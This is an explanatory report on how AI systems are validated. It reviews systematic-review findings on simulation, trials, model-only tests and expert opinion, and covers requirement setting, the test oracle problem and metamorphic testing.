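# How AI systems are validated: what systematic reviews find about the methods in use and the gaps in testing for safety and reliability

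## What validating an AI system means, and what a systematic review can show

Validating an AI system means showing that the finished system meets its users' real needs in the setting where they will use it. Engineers validated aircraft and banking software long before anyone applied the word to AI. Much of their vocabulary still applies, but it fits AI less well because in most current systems no programmer writes out the behaviour rule by rule. Instead, developers give a learning program many examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. The result is a model. An AI system consists of one or more models, other software, hardware and the people who use it.

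Training data are the examples a model learns from. Held-out data are examples that developers keep out of training to test how well the model handles new cases. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it answer questions and write code. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes many steps and uses tools, such as a web browser, to reach a goal.

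### A good detector in a bad car

Model validation means measuring how well a trained model predicts on data it was not trained on. For example, the developers of a car's pedestrian detector, a model that marks the people in each camera image, might test it on thousands of held-out street photographs and find that it detects 99 per cent of the people in them.

A car can hit a pedestrian even when its detector makes no mistake. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when the detector marks a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. The control software waits one second before it acts, to avoid braking for harmless objects such as plastic bags. The car covers about 14 metres in that second, which leaves 11 metres for braking. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 22 kilometres an hour.

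Suppose the written specification allows one second between detection and braking. An engineer who times the delay and finds one second has verified the system, which means showing that it meets its specification, whether or not the specification is adequate. Here the specification is inadequate because it allows too long a delay. System validation, which tests the whole system in or near its real setting, would have exposed this fault with a dummy on a test track. Halving the delay would let the car stop with four metres to spare, with the same detector and the same score on photographs.

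Reliability is how consistently a system performs correctly over repeated use under stated conditions. If the repaired car stops in time on 99 identical runs but hits the dummy on the hundredth because the camera feed stalls, its reliability falls short. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also defines reliability over a given period and under given conditions. Some writers use the term more broadly. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) includes stability "in different environments", which most engineers would call robustness, the degree to which a system keeps performing correctly when its inputs or conditions change.

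Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from a system in use. The unrepaired car is unsafe even though every part of it worked as specified. But safety alone does not make a system valid, because a system can be safe and still be useless, like a car that never leaves the garage.

Testing the parts of a system is weaker evidence about the whole in AI than in most engineering. Engineers usually test a complicated product's units separately and then test how they fit together. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard on AI testing explains that this approach often fails for AI because models behave unpredictably, components influence each other in many directions, and people treat the system differently once it is in use. A better model also may not make a better system. *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021)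 cites work on self-configuring software in which a less accurate model outperformed more accurate ones once the researchers chose a more suitable measure.

### One word in three fields

Software engineers mostly use "validation" as above. Myllyaho and colleagues take their definition from a standard of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Under that standard, validation ensures that a product meets its stakeholders' "true needs and expectations", meaning that the team built the right product. A supplier can therefore verify a system against a client's specification without knowing much about the client, but validation requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the user, as NIST points out. Myllyaho and colleagues add continuous validation, which covers checks and safeguards that operate after deployment, since a system or the world around it may change.

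In machine learning, "validation" has a much narrower meaning. *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) divides the development of a medical model into training, tuning and testing. During tuning, developers compare versions of the model and adjust the settings that training does not determine. During testing, they measure the finished model, typically on held-out data. Machine-learning researchers use "validation" only for the tuning step, whereas in medicine and ordinary speech it means testing the finished product.

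The difference between tuning and testing matters because developers choose the version of a model that scores best on the tuning data, so that score overstates how well the model performs. Kim and colleagues read 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images and found that 118 used "validation" to mean tuning, 74 to mean testing and 9 to mean both. One paper used 400 items for training, 45 for "validation" and 95 for an independent test. Another used a "tuning set" to pick its best model and a "validation set" to evaluate it. Medical journals used the term no more consistently than the rest.

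Medical researchers also distinguish internal from external validation. Internal validation uses data from the same source as the development data, so testing on a held-out portion of one hospital's scans is still internal. External validation uses data from other places, times or people. Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and practices, so a model may be used on data unlike the data it was developed on, which is called distribution shift.

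Definitions of validation conflict even in general writing on assurance. Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, adopt a definition of validation as checking that a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is close to what Myllyaho and colleagues would call verification. They also quote a US Department of Defense definition, written for simulations, that is based on how accurately a model represents its subject. The matter is still unsettled. NIST published a draft evaluation method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until 6 October 2026 on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

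### How a systematic review is made

Because usage is this loose, a reader can learn only a limited amount from single papers about how people validate AI systems. A systematic review searches the literature by a stated procedure, selects papers by stated criteria and extracts the same data from each. In a narrative review, such as the orthopaedic guide by Winkler and colleagues, the authors have more freedom to choose what to discuss, and a reader can less easily tell what they left out.

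The review by Myllyaho and colleagues began with a search string, a set of terms that a database matches against titles, keywords and abstracts. A paper had to match all three parts of the string: a name for AI or for a typical AI system; "validation" together with at least one of "verification", "testing" or "v-model" (a scheme that pairs stages of design with stages of testing); and a word such as "user" or "industry". The extra terms in the second part were meant to exclude the many papers that use "validation" only in the machine-learning sense. Searches of four databases between November 2019 and March 2020 produced 1,164 different papers. The wording of a search string affects which papers a review finds. This one named robots and self-driving cars, and Myllyaho and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped make those fields so prominent in their results.

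The reviewers then screened titles, abstracts and keywords, and kept the 372 papers that presented or applied a way of validating an AI system with at least two components or a clear direct use. After reading the full texts, they excluded papers that were shorter than six pages, came from workshops or other minor venues, or turned out not to validate anything, which left 142. Finally, they graded each study for realism on a six-level scale and kept the 90 in the top three levels. A study of a robot avoiding a single box in an ordinary room would be excluded, but one that tested the same robot on a carefully planned obstacle course could be kept.

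The reviewers filled in a form with twelve fields for each of the ninety papers, including the system's domain, its task, the worst probable result of a malfunction and the validation method. This step, called data extraction, makes counting possible, but it also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a given test was, say, a simulation or a trial. The first author made most of these decisions alone and took unclear cases to the others. They acknowledge the weakness that a case that looks clear to one person may not look clear to another. Kim and colleagues divided the reading among four people and took doubtful papers to a meeting with a fifth, more experienced reviewer.

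A stricter remedy is to have two people code the same papers separately and to report how far they agree. The raw percentage can mislead. If each coder puts 80 per cent of the papers in one of two categories, they will agree on 68 per cent by luck alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, removes the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

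Agreement on 84 per cent of the papers then gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A review with one main coder has no such figure.

Some review teams now use language models for parts of the work, so the models need validating too. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, requires the team to test the tool on each task it will perform. For screening, the team measures how many of the relevant papers the tool finds, using a pilot set coded by people as the reference. If the tool fails, the team must recalibrate it.

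Scoping and mapping reviews also search by a stated method, but their aims differ. A systematic review in the strict sense asks a narrow question and usually weighs the quality of each study. A scoping review surveys what exists on a broad subject, often without grading it. A mapping review sorts papers into categories and counts them to show where research is concentrated and where it is missing. A review's label does not guarantee its method. Batarseh and colleagues call their survey systematic, but in explaining how they chose articles they list only search terms and types of publication, and do not mention the staged screening described above. They also scored each method out of ten, with two of those points given for its authors' own claims of success. The survey is therefore much more useful as a catalogue of methods than as evidence that they work.

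### What the counts leave out

Companies deploy many systems that are never described in published papers. Myllyaho and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as a picture of industry, and by their own grading only three of the ninety papers described a system in active industrial use. An alternative is to survey developers directly. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 37 responses on this point, puts the share who did no verification or validation of the models they worked with at 6 per cent. That percentage doesn't match any whole number of people out of 37, so it probably counts ticked answers, of which each person could give several. Either way, it rests on a small number of people who chose to reply.

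It is also hard to know what to conclude when a paper doesn't mention validation. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) is a scoping review of work from two conferences on the ethics and fairness of AI, and 34 of its 43 papers did not explicitly give any verification or validation approach. If the other nine reported truthfully, at least 21 per cent of the papers had such a check, but the true share could be higher because some of the 34 may have had one without reporting it. Myllyaho and colleagues had the same difficulty with ordinary software tests, such as tests of single components. Many of these tests were not mentioned in the papers they reviewed, but the reviewers thought it unlikely that nobody had run them. Still, an unreported check is of little help to anyone deciding whether to trust a particular system.

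A review's inclusion criteria can partly determine its results. Myllyaho and colleagues included only papers that validated a system, so all ninety papers in their review did. They would have found the same even if nine hundred other papers had validated nothing, and they say they do not know how common such papers are. Percentages from a review like this describe only validated systems.

A percentage reported in a review can change a lot depending on which papers are counted. Kim and colleagues took their papers from two earlier systematic reviews, of 516 and 82 papers, and had 306 left after removing unsuitable and duplicate items. They then excluded 105 that never used "validation" for a step of development. The 118 papers that used the word only for tuning make up 59 per cent of the remaining 201, but 39 per cent of the 306.

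The reviews also cover very different stretches of time, and the searches by Myllyaho and colleagues ended before language models became everyday products.

| Review | Field | Period covered | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myllyaho and colleagues | AI systems in many domains | 2001–2020 | 90 papers |
| Batarseh and colleagues | Methods of AI assurance | 1985–2021 | Over 200 papers |
| Kim and colleagues | Deep learning for diagnosis from medical images | 2012–2019 | 201 papers |
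| Larger review used by Kim and colleagues | Machine learning for diagnosis from medical images | January–August 2018 | 516 papers |
| Smaller review used by Kim and colleagues | Deep learning compared with health professionals | January 2012–June 2019 | 82 papers |

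## Which validation methods published studies use

Myllyaho and colleagues reviewed how researchers in any field validate whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. The ninety papers they kept all tested something close to a usable product in realistic conditions. The reviewers judged that 65 of the studies took place in realistic but not real surroundings and 22 in real ones, while three concerned systems in active industrial use.

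Of the 90 systems, 21 are robots, 13 are commercial products, 12 are industrial, 10 are cars and 7 are medical. In 31 papers, the system only recognises or classifies something, such as a defect in a metal part. The reviewers also recorded the worst probable result of a malfunction, ignoring freak accidents. For example, a drone that checks whether crops are ripe could fall on somebody, but it is much more likely to misjudge the crop and cost the farmer money, so they would class its failure as economic. The worst probable result was death for 17 systems, economic loss for 28 and a nuisance for 17.

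The reviewers grouped the papers by what the researchers had done, rather than by a preset list of methods. This gave four families: simulation, trials, tests of the model alone (which the reviewers call model-centred validation) and expert opinion. Simulation and trials divide further by how much of the test is real. A paper that used several methods counts in several rows of this table.

| Method | What is under test | What is artificial | Papers |
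|---|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual simulation | The software, or a virtual copy of the system | The surroundings and any hardware | 18 |
| Hardware-in-the-loop simulation | The software and some physical parts | The surroundings and the remaining parts | 4 |
| System-in-the-loop simulation | The whole system | The surroundings, which imitate some features of the real ones | 9 |
| Trial in a mock environment | The whole system | The surroundings, a deliberate copy of the real ones | 19 |
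| Trial in a real environment | The whole system in its intended use | Little, though testers may choose the cases | 36 |
| Model-centred validation | The model | The way the test data reach it | 15 |
| Expert opinion | The system as an outside expert sees it | Often the scenarios put to the expert | 3 |

### Simulation

In a fully virtual simulation, a program supplies the system's inputs in place of the real world and calculates the effects of the system's actions. In one study in the review, Li and colleagues (2018) modelled real traffic situations, replaced one of the vehicles with a virtual self-driving car, and had the simulator report every breach of a safety rule. Other teams generated combinations of road situations automatically, or planted faults in the software to find fragile components. Such simulations are fast, and nobody gets hurt when the car makes a mistake. Researchers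 can also run them before they have built the full system, which lets them remove some faults early.

The simulator is the weak point, because any difference between it and the real world can produce a wrong result. Li and colleagues themselves note that it is hard to prove a simulator valid. Myllyaho and colleagues add that many papers demonstrated their simulators on only one or two example cases.

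Hardware-in-the-loop simulation replaces some virtual parts with physical ones. Kang, Lee and Chung (2018) connected a real steering wheel to a traffic simulator and used the wheel's angle to judge how well their system kept its lane. Grammatikopoulou and colleagues (2018) tested software that estimates the depth of microscopic robots. They passed images of 3D-printed stand-ins through the system's own microscope instead of feeding them straight to the software.

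Tests like these can expose faults that arise between hardware and software. In the earlier example, the car's control software waited a second before braking, and its camera feed stalled once in a hundred runs. A fully virtual test could have revealed the delay, but finding the stall would probably have required the real camera. The method is of little use for systems without their own hardware, and all four examples in the review are cars or robots.

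System-in-the-loop simulation runs the whole system in clearly artificial surroundings. Portugal and colleagues (2019) built a service robot for a care centre for elderly people and first tested it in a laboratory on tasks such as entering a room, approaching a person and recognising them. In later tests, the robot's prompt "touch me" led people to touch it anywhere on its body instead of on its screen. The laboratory tests could show that the robot carried out its tasks, but they had not revealed this misunderstanding.

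A real system can also be tested in virtual surroundings. Chen, MacDonald and Wünsche (2012) had a drone hover in a laboratory while a simulator copied its movements into a virtual landscape, where the drone followed a virtual cow.

Engineers of self-driving cars have since analysed more closely how such tests differ from real driving. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes a perception gap, because simulated sensors do not reproduce real ones, from an actuation gap, because a simulated vehicle does not move exactly like a real one. Putting a real vehicle into a simulated world addresses the actuation gap but leaves much of the perception gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) divides a driving test into six components and notes that a test can combine real and simulated ones. This breakdown is more informative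 than the names in the table, because two hardware-in-the-loop tests may use quite different real components. Readers of such a study therefore need to know which components were real and whether the faults that matter could arise in the simulated ones.

### Trials

In a trial, the system runs as it is, in its intended surroundings or a close copy of them. Chiu and Ko (2017) used a laboratory as the copy when they tested a phone application that chose music according to the listener's heartbeat, to help students work more efficiently. The application was complete, and students used it as intended, while studying. But the room was probably unfamiliar to them, and they did not necessarily come at a time when they wanted to study. Since many things influence people's emotions, the result may not apply in a bedroom or a library.

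Testing in a mock environment avoids damaging the real one or endangering bystanders. A mock environment differs from system-in-the-loop simulation only in how closely it copies the real surroundings, and the reviewers admit that the distinction can be arbitrary.

A trial in real surroundings can reveal faults in the sensors, the communication between components and the way people use the system, because every component is present. Mwamba, Fourie and van den Heever (2019) built a game to help screen children for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Children played while an instructor observed them, and the application used data from both the game and the instructor to predict whether each child had ADHD. The team then compared the predictions with medical diagnoses. They deliberately included children with and without a diagnosis, so the proportions may have differed from those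 a clinic would see.

The trial also had too few children to give full confidence in the application, a weakness discussed in the paper. Small samples are common because trials take so much work. When the failure being studied is rare, a large enough trial can be impossible. For example, showing by road tests alone that self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers would take hundreds of millions of miles.

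### Testing the model alone, and asking an expert

Model-centred validation assumes that the system will work if the model does. Zong (2019) tested a model that predicts defects in financial software on data held out from training, and found that it predicted most of those cases correctly. Baumeister, Bregenzer and Puppe (2007) ran "torture tests", in which they slightly altered the inputs, or changed or deleted small pieces of the model, to see how its performance suffered.

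The reviewers distinguish model-centred tests from trials by how the test data are collected. A study counts as a trial if researchers collect the data as the finished system would, for example by measuring fresh salad leaves with the system's own equipment. It is model-centred if they use a stored dataset. Tests on stored data may miss problems such as bad lighting or a dirty lens. They also miss everything that happens after the model produces its output. Model-centred tests suit simple systems best, and ten of the fifteen systems validated this way consisted of little more than a model and a user interface.

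Validation by expert opinion relies on someone outside the development team, usually a person who knows the field in which the system will work. Pottebaum and colleagues (2012) interviewed fire officers about a system that supports decisions on emergency resources. Given scenarios, the officers explained which features would help them and which defects or delays they could tolerate. They also indicated that they would accept lower accuracy, which gave the developers a threshold to work towards.

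That threshold depends on what the users need, so no amount of test data could have produced it. But a short session with a few experts can easily miss an important scenario. Begum and colleagues (2012) instead compared their system's decisions with an expert's. The system monitors the mental state of professional drivers from their heartbeat. The reviewers rated its failure as potentially lethal, yet expert opinion was the only validation method they found in the paper.

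### How often researchers use each method

Trials are the commonest method by a wide margin.

| Method | Papers using only this method | Papers combining it with others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 42 | 13 | 55 |
| Simulation | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| Model-centred validation | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Expert opinion | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Seventy-seven of the 90 papers used a single validation method. The other 13 all included a trial, and 11 of them paired it with a simulation.

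Some of the review's figures are inconsistent. The number of papers with model-centred tests is 16 in the text but 15 in the table. The text's list of those papers has 15 entries, so 16 looks like a mistake. For papers with safeguards after deployment, the figure is 13 in the conclusion but 14 in the results section and the appendix. These differences are too small to affect the ranking.

The reviewers were more seriously inconsistent about the trials. They classed 36 as taking place in a real environment, but when they graded the same papers for realism, they put 19 of them, including the ADHD study, at the level for surroundings that are "realistic, yet not real". The two judgements may rest on slightly different ideas of a real environment, but a second coder would probably have exposed the conflict. Until somebody recodes the papers, it is safer to say that between 17 and 36 of the ninety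 systems had a trial in a real environment.

The search string's tilt towards robots and self-driving cars raises simulation's share of the papers, because simulation is popular in those fields. According to the appendix, 21 of the 31 papers on robots and cars (68 per cent) used simulation, compared with only 10 of the other 59 (17 per cent). If robots and cars had made up a tenth of the papers instead of a third, simulation's share would have been about 22 per cent (0.1 × 68 + 0.9 × 17) instead of 34. The share of papers with a trial is 61 per cent in both groups, so it hardly depends on this mix. That trials are more common than simulation is therefore one of the review's firmer findings, at least for papers that report a validation.

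Systems whose failure could kill should ideally have the strongest evidence, but for eight of the 17 in this category, the published evidence came only from simulation. Five had simulation and a trial, three had only a trial, and one had only expert opinion. Four of the eight simulation-only papers, however, were mainly about a testing method and used the system as an illustration. It is also reasonable to keep a dangerous system off the road until it has done well in a simulator.

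Only 14 papers reported continuous validation, in the form of failure monitors, backup controllers, duplicated components, voting between components, or limits on inputs and outputs. These safeguards were reported more often for systems whose failure could kill (6 of 17) than for other systems (8 of 73). Myllyaho and colleagues caution that a paper may leave out a safeguard because it covers the system only up to the first successful test. Thirteen of the papers that reported no safeguard focused on a testing tool or method and had little reason to describe a system's later use.

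Seventy-six of the papers also contained no discussion of the validity of their results, for instance whether the sample was large enough or the setting representative. The reviewers scored each paper out of three for how well it described its context, design and validity, and only seven papers reached 2.5. None of those seven was an example of hardware-in-the-loop simulation, and none relied on model-centred tests or expert opinion. The review's findings on the strengths of those three methods therefore rest on lower-scoring studies than its findings on trials.

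### Choosing methods and putting them in order

The findings suggest choosing a validation method first by how dangerous a failure would be, although no study in the review applied all the methods to one system and counted the faults each found. If a failure could injure someone, early tests belong in a simulator, where the team can also create emergencies on purpose. Developers of a music recommender can test with real users sooner. Myllyaho and colleagues accept that not every system needs the same degree of validation, since people tolerate an annoying failure more readily than a fatal one.

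A real-world trial can cost less than simulation when the surroundings are simple, because a good simulator is expensive to build. A fixed camera that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, for example, probably needs no virtual factory. For a car that must handle every kind of junction and weather, a simulator can be worth the expense because each further test costs almost nothing. Model-centred tests are cheap for almost any system once good data exist, but they cover only a small part of what can go wrong in a system with many components.

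A sensible sequence of validation methods moves toward greater realism, beginning with methods that find faults with little effort and ending with those that make the fewest assumptions about the world. Zhou, Yang and Zheng (2019) followed this sequence with a program that schedules work in a factory for aero-engine blades. They measured the model's errors statistically, compared the program with benchmark applications, and then ran a trial. The program is one of three systems in the review that were in industrial use. Balta and colleagues (2017), whose search-and-rescue robots are another of the three, divided the trial into stages, moving from small, simple missions to the full task.

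Experts belong at the start of such a sequence as well as at the end. The fire officers could say what accuracy they needed before the developers spent money trying to reach it. Similarly, the "touch me" episode is a reason to let ordinary users try a system early, even in a laboratory, as long as the developers have not told them how it works.

A later test can also correct an earlier one. If a car brakes in 14 metres in the simulator but 17 on the track, the simulator is wrong, and some of its earlier passes may be wrong too. A team that never returns to the simulator after the trial misses the chance to correct it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* applies the term real2sim to work that uses real-world information to build or calibrate simulated content.

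Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, propose a more formal ordering of verification methods for the study of bias in AI systems. They rank the methods by rigour, from basic performance measures to continuous monitoring in production. They also separate two questions: whether a model's behaviour results from its intended design or from an accidental pattern in the data, and whether its performance extends beyond the test conditions. Trials address the second question. The first is a useful addition because a system can pass a trial by relying on an accidental pattern, then fail when that pattern disappears.

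Ordinary software tests also belong in the sequence, although the ninety papers hardly mention them. A unit test checks one small piece of a program by comparing its output with a known correct answer. This is difficult when many answers are acceptable, such as when a car could safely take several paths through traffic. But Myllyaho and colleagues point out that some answers should never change. For example, a robot should probably always stop at a steep slope, and a lending program should probably always reject an applicant with no income or assets. Developers can collect such cases and rerun them whenever the system changes, which is especially useful for systems that keep learning.

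### Earlier and later evidence

Before this review, the main survey of machine-learning testing was by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2020). According to Myllyaho and colleagues, it dealt mostly with offline testing, which amounts to model validation, and much less with online testing, which examines a complete system. Zhang and colleagues called for more research on online testing, and the review of the ninety papers was partly a response.

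Later surveys were not much broader. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024) describes the existing work on machine learning as limited to either one area, such as autonomous systems, or one activity, such as testing or formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. The catalogue by Batarseh and colleagues is broad, but it sorts assurance methods by branch of AI, so it does not show how often researchers choose a trial over a simulation.

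The reviewers suspected that software tests had been run but not reported in the papers. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) examined the code of nearly 3,000 GitHub projects. Only 954 of them (33 per cent) contained any unit tests, but 94 per cent contained code for evaluating a model. In the projects with test files, the tests directly covered a median of 6 per cent of the functions. These figures suggest that many developers test the model and neglect the software around it. They may not hold for companies' systems, because most of the projects are libraries and frameworks rather than finished products.

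Developers in safety-critical fields, by contrast, reported using unit and integration testing almost as often as simulation-based testing. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* describes a survey from spring 2019 in which 34 people stated how they had checked autonomous components during development. Simulation-based testing received 20 per cent, unit and integration testing 19 per cent and manual reviews 18 per cent. These percentages, too, seem to be shares of all ticked answers. The respondents worked mainly in fields such as space and aviation. Only 12 per cent of their components used machine learning, and unit tests are easier to write for components that don't use it. So the reviewers' suspicion may hold for traditional engineering organisations but not for much of the machine-learning code on GitHub.

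Among 36 respondents to the same survey, 83 per cent had checked their software's performance and 78 per cent its correctness, but only 56 per cent had checked its safety and 11 per cent its security. A count of methods would not show this gap, because a team may run an excellent simulation without using it to test whether an attacker could take control.

Methods also vary with the research community. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* covers conference papers on ethics and fairness, nine of which reported some verification or validation. Five of these used surveys, and two more used studies with domain experts. One of the five was an experiment with 300 participants on how trust in an AI adviser grows, erodes and recovers. These papers rely mainly on human judgement because they test people's trust, whereas human judgement is rarely used for the robots and industrial tools.

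The largest change since 2020 is the arrival of agents built on language models. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) mapped 262 papers from January 2019 to March 2026 on validating systems that act over many steps. They recorded the kinds of evidence each paper contributed, which could be more than one. Benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule) appeared in 183 papers. Mechanisms that monitor a running system and stop or contain violations appeared in 58. Closed-loop tests with a physical process, including simulations and field trials, appeared in 22, and work on detecting change after deployment appeared in 11.

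These figures come from different kinds of papers, so they don't show that benchmarks have replaced trials. Most of the ninety earlier papers presented a system and reported how its builders had checked it. Mirto and colleagues included a paper only if its main contribution was to validation, testing, monitoring or a similar activity, and counted a benchmark only when the paper built its own suite or protocol. Their map therefore shows what validation researchers are producing, but is little evidence of how the builders of a given agent test it.

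Some of their benchmarks would not count as model-centred in the earlier taxonomy either. The mapping study excluded tests of a single question and answer, so a typical benchmark in it has an agent work through a task in an artificial setting, such as a mock office. This is close to system-in-the-loop simulation. Like the care robot's laboratory, it may fail to expose misunderstandings because it lacks the people and surroundings that would reveal them.

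Benchmarks seem to have become predominant only recently. Of the 262 papers, 209 date from 2025 or the first three months of 2026. Papers mainly about whether an agent behaves acceptably, nearly all of which contributed benchmarks, make up 44 per cent of these 209 but 26 per cent of the 53 older papers. The count of physical tests is less reliable, because all six safety papers that contributed one were found only in the IEEE database, which the team had searched with its broadest query.

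Mirto and colleagues repeated one weakness of the earlier review by having one person select the papers, with nobody checking a sample of the rejected ones. They partly fixed another by having a second reviewer independently assign all 262 papers to their main concern, such as behaviour or safety. The two reviewers agreed on 226 papers (kappa = 0.81). But only one person coded the kinds of evidence, so no second reviewer checked the figure of 183 benchmarks.

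## Stating what the system must do before testing it

A trial, a simulation and a benchmark all need a rule for deciding what counts as a pass. Engineers usually arrive at that rule in three steps. First, they turn a need, such as protecting pedestrians, into a requirement, which states what the system must do and in which conditions. They then turn the requirement into a measurable property, such as a car's stopping distance. Finally, they choose a test oracle, which is the means of judging whether an output is correct, such as a tape measure for stopping distance.

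All three steps are harder when a system has learned its behaviour from examples. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers do not build large language models to a full specification of their behaviour. They discover much of what a model can do only after training it, so testing may start before anyone has written a requirement. The developers of a pedestrian detector know better what they want, but they express most of it through example photographs, which do not specify how far away a pedestrian must be before a miss is acceptable.

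### From a need to a number

Even for a narrow task, turning a need into a numerical requirement takes a lot of work. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the example of a warning system for taxiing aircraft. A model checks camera images for "No Entry" signs, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches one.

The system must warn pilots of signs marking prohibited areas so that aircraft stay out of them. Because the pilots also watch for these signs, a safety assessment rated the loss of the warning as a minor failure, which regulatory guidance allows once per 1,000 flight hours. The assessment divided this allowance among the possible causes, with missed signs allotted 4 failures per 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so the detector may miss at most 2 in every 10,000 signs.

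Nobody can check that limit directly on a set of photographs. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the detector must work from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The detector processes twelve images, and the software confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection.

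Suppose six detections in twelve images are enough and the model misses the sign in 12 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the software will overlook a sign in 1.6 of every 10,000 encounters, which is within the limit. But successive images from a moving aircraft look much alike, so a model that misses a sign in glare will probably miss it in the next image too. In the extreme case, where the model detects the sign in either all twelve images or none, the software overlooks the sign in 12 per cent of encounters, 600 times the limit. A requirement that limits only the share of missed images is therefore incomplete.

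The number also depends on where the aircraft flies. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, so chance enters only through the images it meets. Pai accordingly defines the probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs x:

P(failure) = Σ [1 if the model is wrong on x, otherwise 0] × P(x)

P(x) is how often x occurs in use. A team that tests only at sunny airports has not measured the failure rate at foggy ones.

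The established guidelines for ordinary aircraft software require stricter development for more dangerous functions instead of using failure probabilities. According to Pai, current aviation guidance on machine learning does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety target.

### The oracle problem

A clear requirement is of little use to a tester who cannot tell whether an output meets it. This difficulty, known as the oracle problem, is much older than today's AI. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) collects 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorts them by where the oracle comes from.

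| Source of the oracle | Example | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| A formal specification | A formula that every output must satisfy | 317 |
| Other evidence about the program | An earlier version, or its documentation | 245 |
| General knowledge | A crash is nearly always a fault | 76 |
| No automatic oracle | A person judges the outputs | 56 |

An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A check for crashes isn't sound, because it accepts any wrong answer from a program that keeps running. A unit test that compares a program's summary of an article with one stored summary rejects every other good summary, so it isn't complete. A driving test that stores only one safe path through traffic is incomplete for the same reason. If there are twenty safe paths, a car that chooses evenly among them will fail 95 per cent of the time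 without making a mistake.

Regression tests, which developers rerun after each change, have a related weakness. Barr and colleagues explain that developers who use them assume the previous version of the program can serve as the oracle. That works when a programmer edits one function and expects everything else to stay the same. But retraining a pedestrian detector can shift every box it draws by a pixel or two, and a strict comparison would report thousands of failures. A looser comparison of overall scores can hide new errors, because the score stays the same if the new version finds 50 people the old one missed but misses 50 others the old one found.

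When no automatic oracle exists to check the outputs, people have to judge them, which is slow and expensive. Testers can instead ask only whether the system does at least as well as the people or older system it replaces. Lee and colleagues note that this weakens the argument for safety, because in many cases nobody formally certified those people or that system.

### Testing a relation instead of an answer

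Metamorphic testing reduces the need for an oracle by checking how the outputs of two or more runs relate. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates eˣ. A tester who doesn't know the value of e⁰·³ can still check that the program's answers for 0.3 and −0.3 multiply to 1. *MarMot* (2023), a study of monitoring for self-driving systems, gives the example of an image classifier. Slightly brightening an image should leave the classifier's output almost unchanged.

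The same idea works for testing a pedestrian detector on slightly darker images. In a hypothetical example, a tester has 1,000 street photographs, each showing one pedestrian, but no record of where the pedestrians are. A program darkens each photograph by 10 per cent and runs the detector on both versions. A pair passes if the detector marks the same number of people in roughly the same places. Forty pairs fail. Someone then checks all the photographs by hand and finds the following.

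| What the detector did | Photographs | Result of the metamorphic test |
|---|---|---|
| Found the pedestrian in both versions | 920 | Pass |
| Found the pedestrian only in the original | 30 | Violation |
| Found the pedestrian only in the darker version | 10 | Violation |
| Missed the pedestrian in both versions | 40 | Pass |

Each violation means the detector was wrong on the original image, the altered image or both, as *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) explains for software that locates people's joints. Without the check by hand, the tester could not tell which. The detector failed on the original in ten of the 40 violations, so darkness cannot be blamed for all of them.

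The 960 passes are even easier to misread, because a pair also passes when the detector misses the pedestrian in both images. A detector that never marked anybody would therefore pass all 1,000 pairs. In this test, the detector missed the pedestrian in both images in 40 of the passes. Counting those, its miss rate is 5 per cent on the originals and 7 per cent on the darker images, while the violation rate is 4 per cent.

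Testers can remove some of this ambiguity by starting from inputs that the system already handles correctly. *A Two-phase Metamorphic Approach for Testing Industrial Control Systems* (2022) does this for a crane's control system, which follows markers through a camera. The written requirement was that if the system classifies a set of markers correctly without reflections, it should also classify them correctly with reflections. This becomes the relation f(Xₛ) ≡ f(Xₛ ∪ Xₙ), where Xₛ is the set of true markers and Xₙ the added reflections. The team took the markers from logs of correct runs and confirmed them in a first test session, so any violation had to be an error on the altered input. This approach requires a trusted set of answers to begin with.

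A relation doesn't have to require equal outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that looks for lesions in a medical image. If a tester adds an independent region to the image, the program should still find everything it found before, though it may find more. Equality is also too strict for systems whose output varies from run to run, as a chatbot's wording usually does. Barr and colleagues describe a version of the method for these systems that compares outputs statistically.

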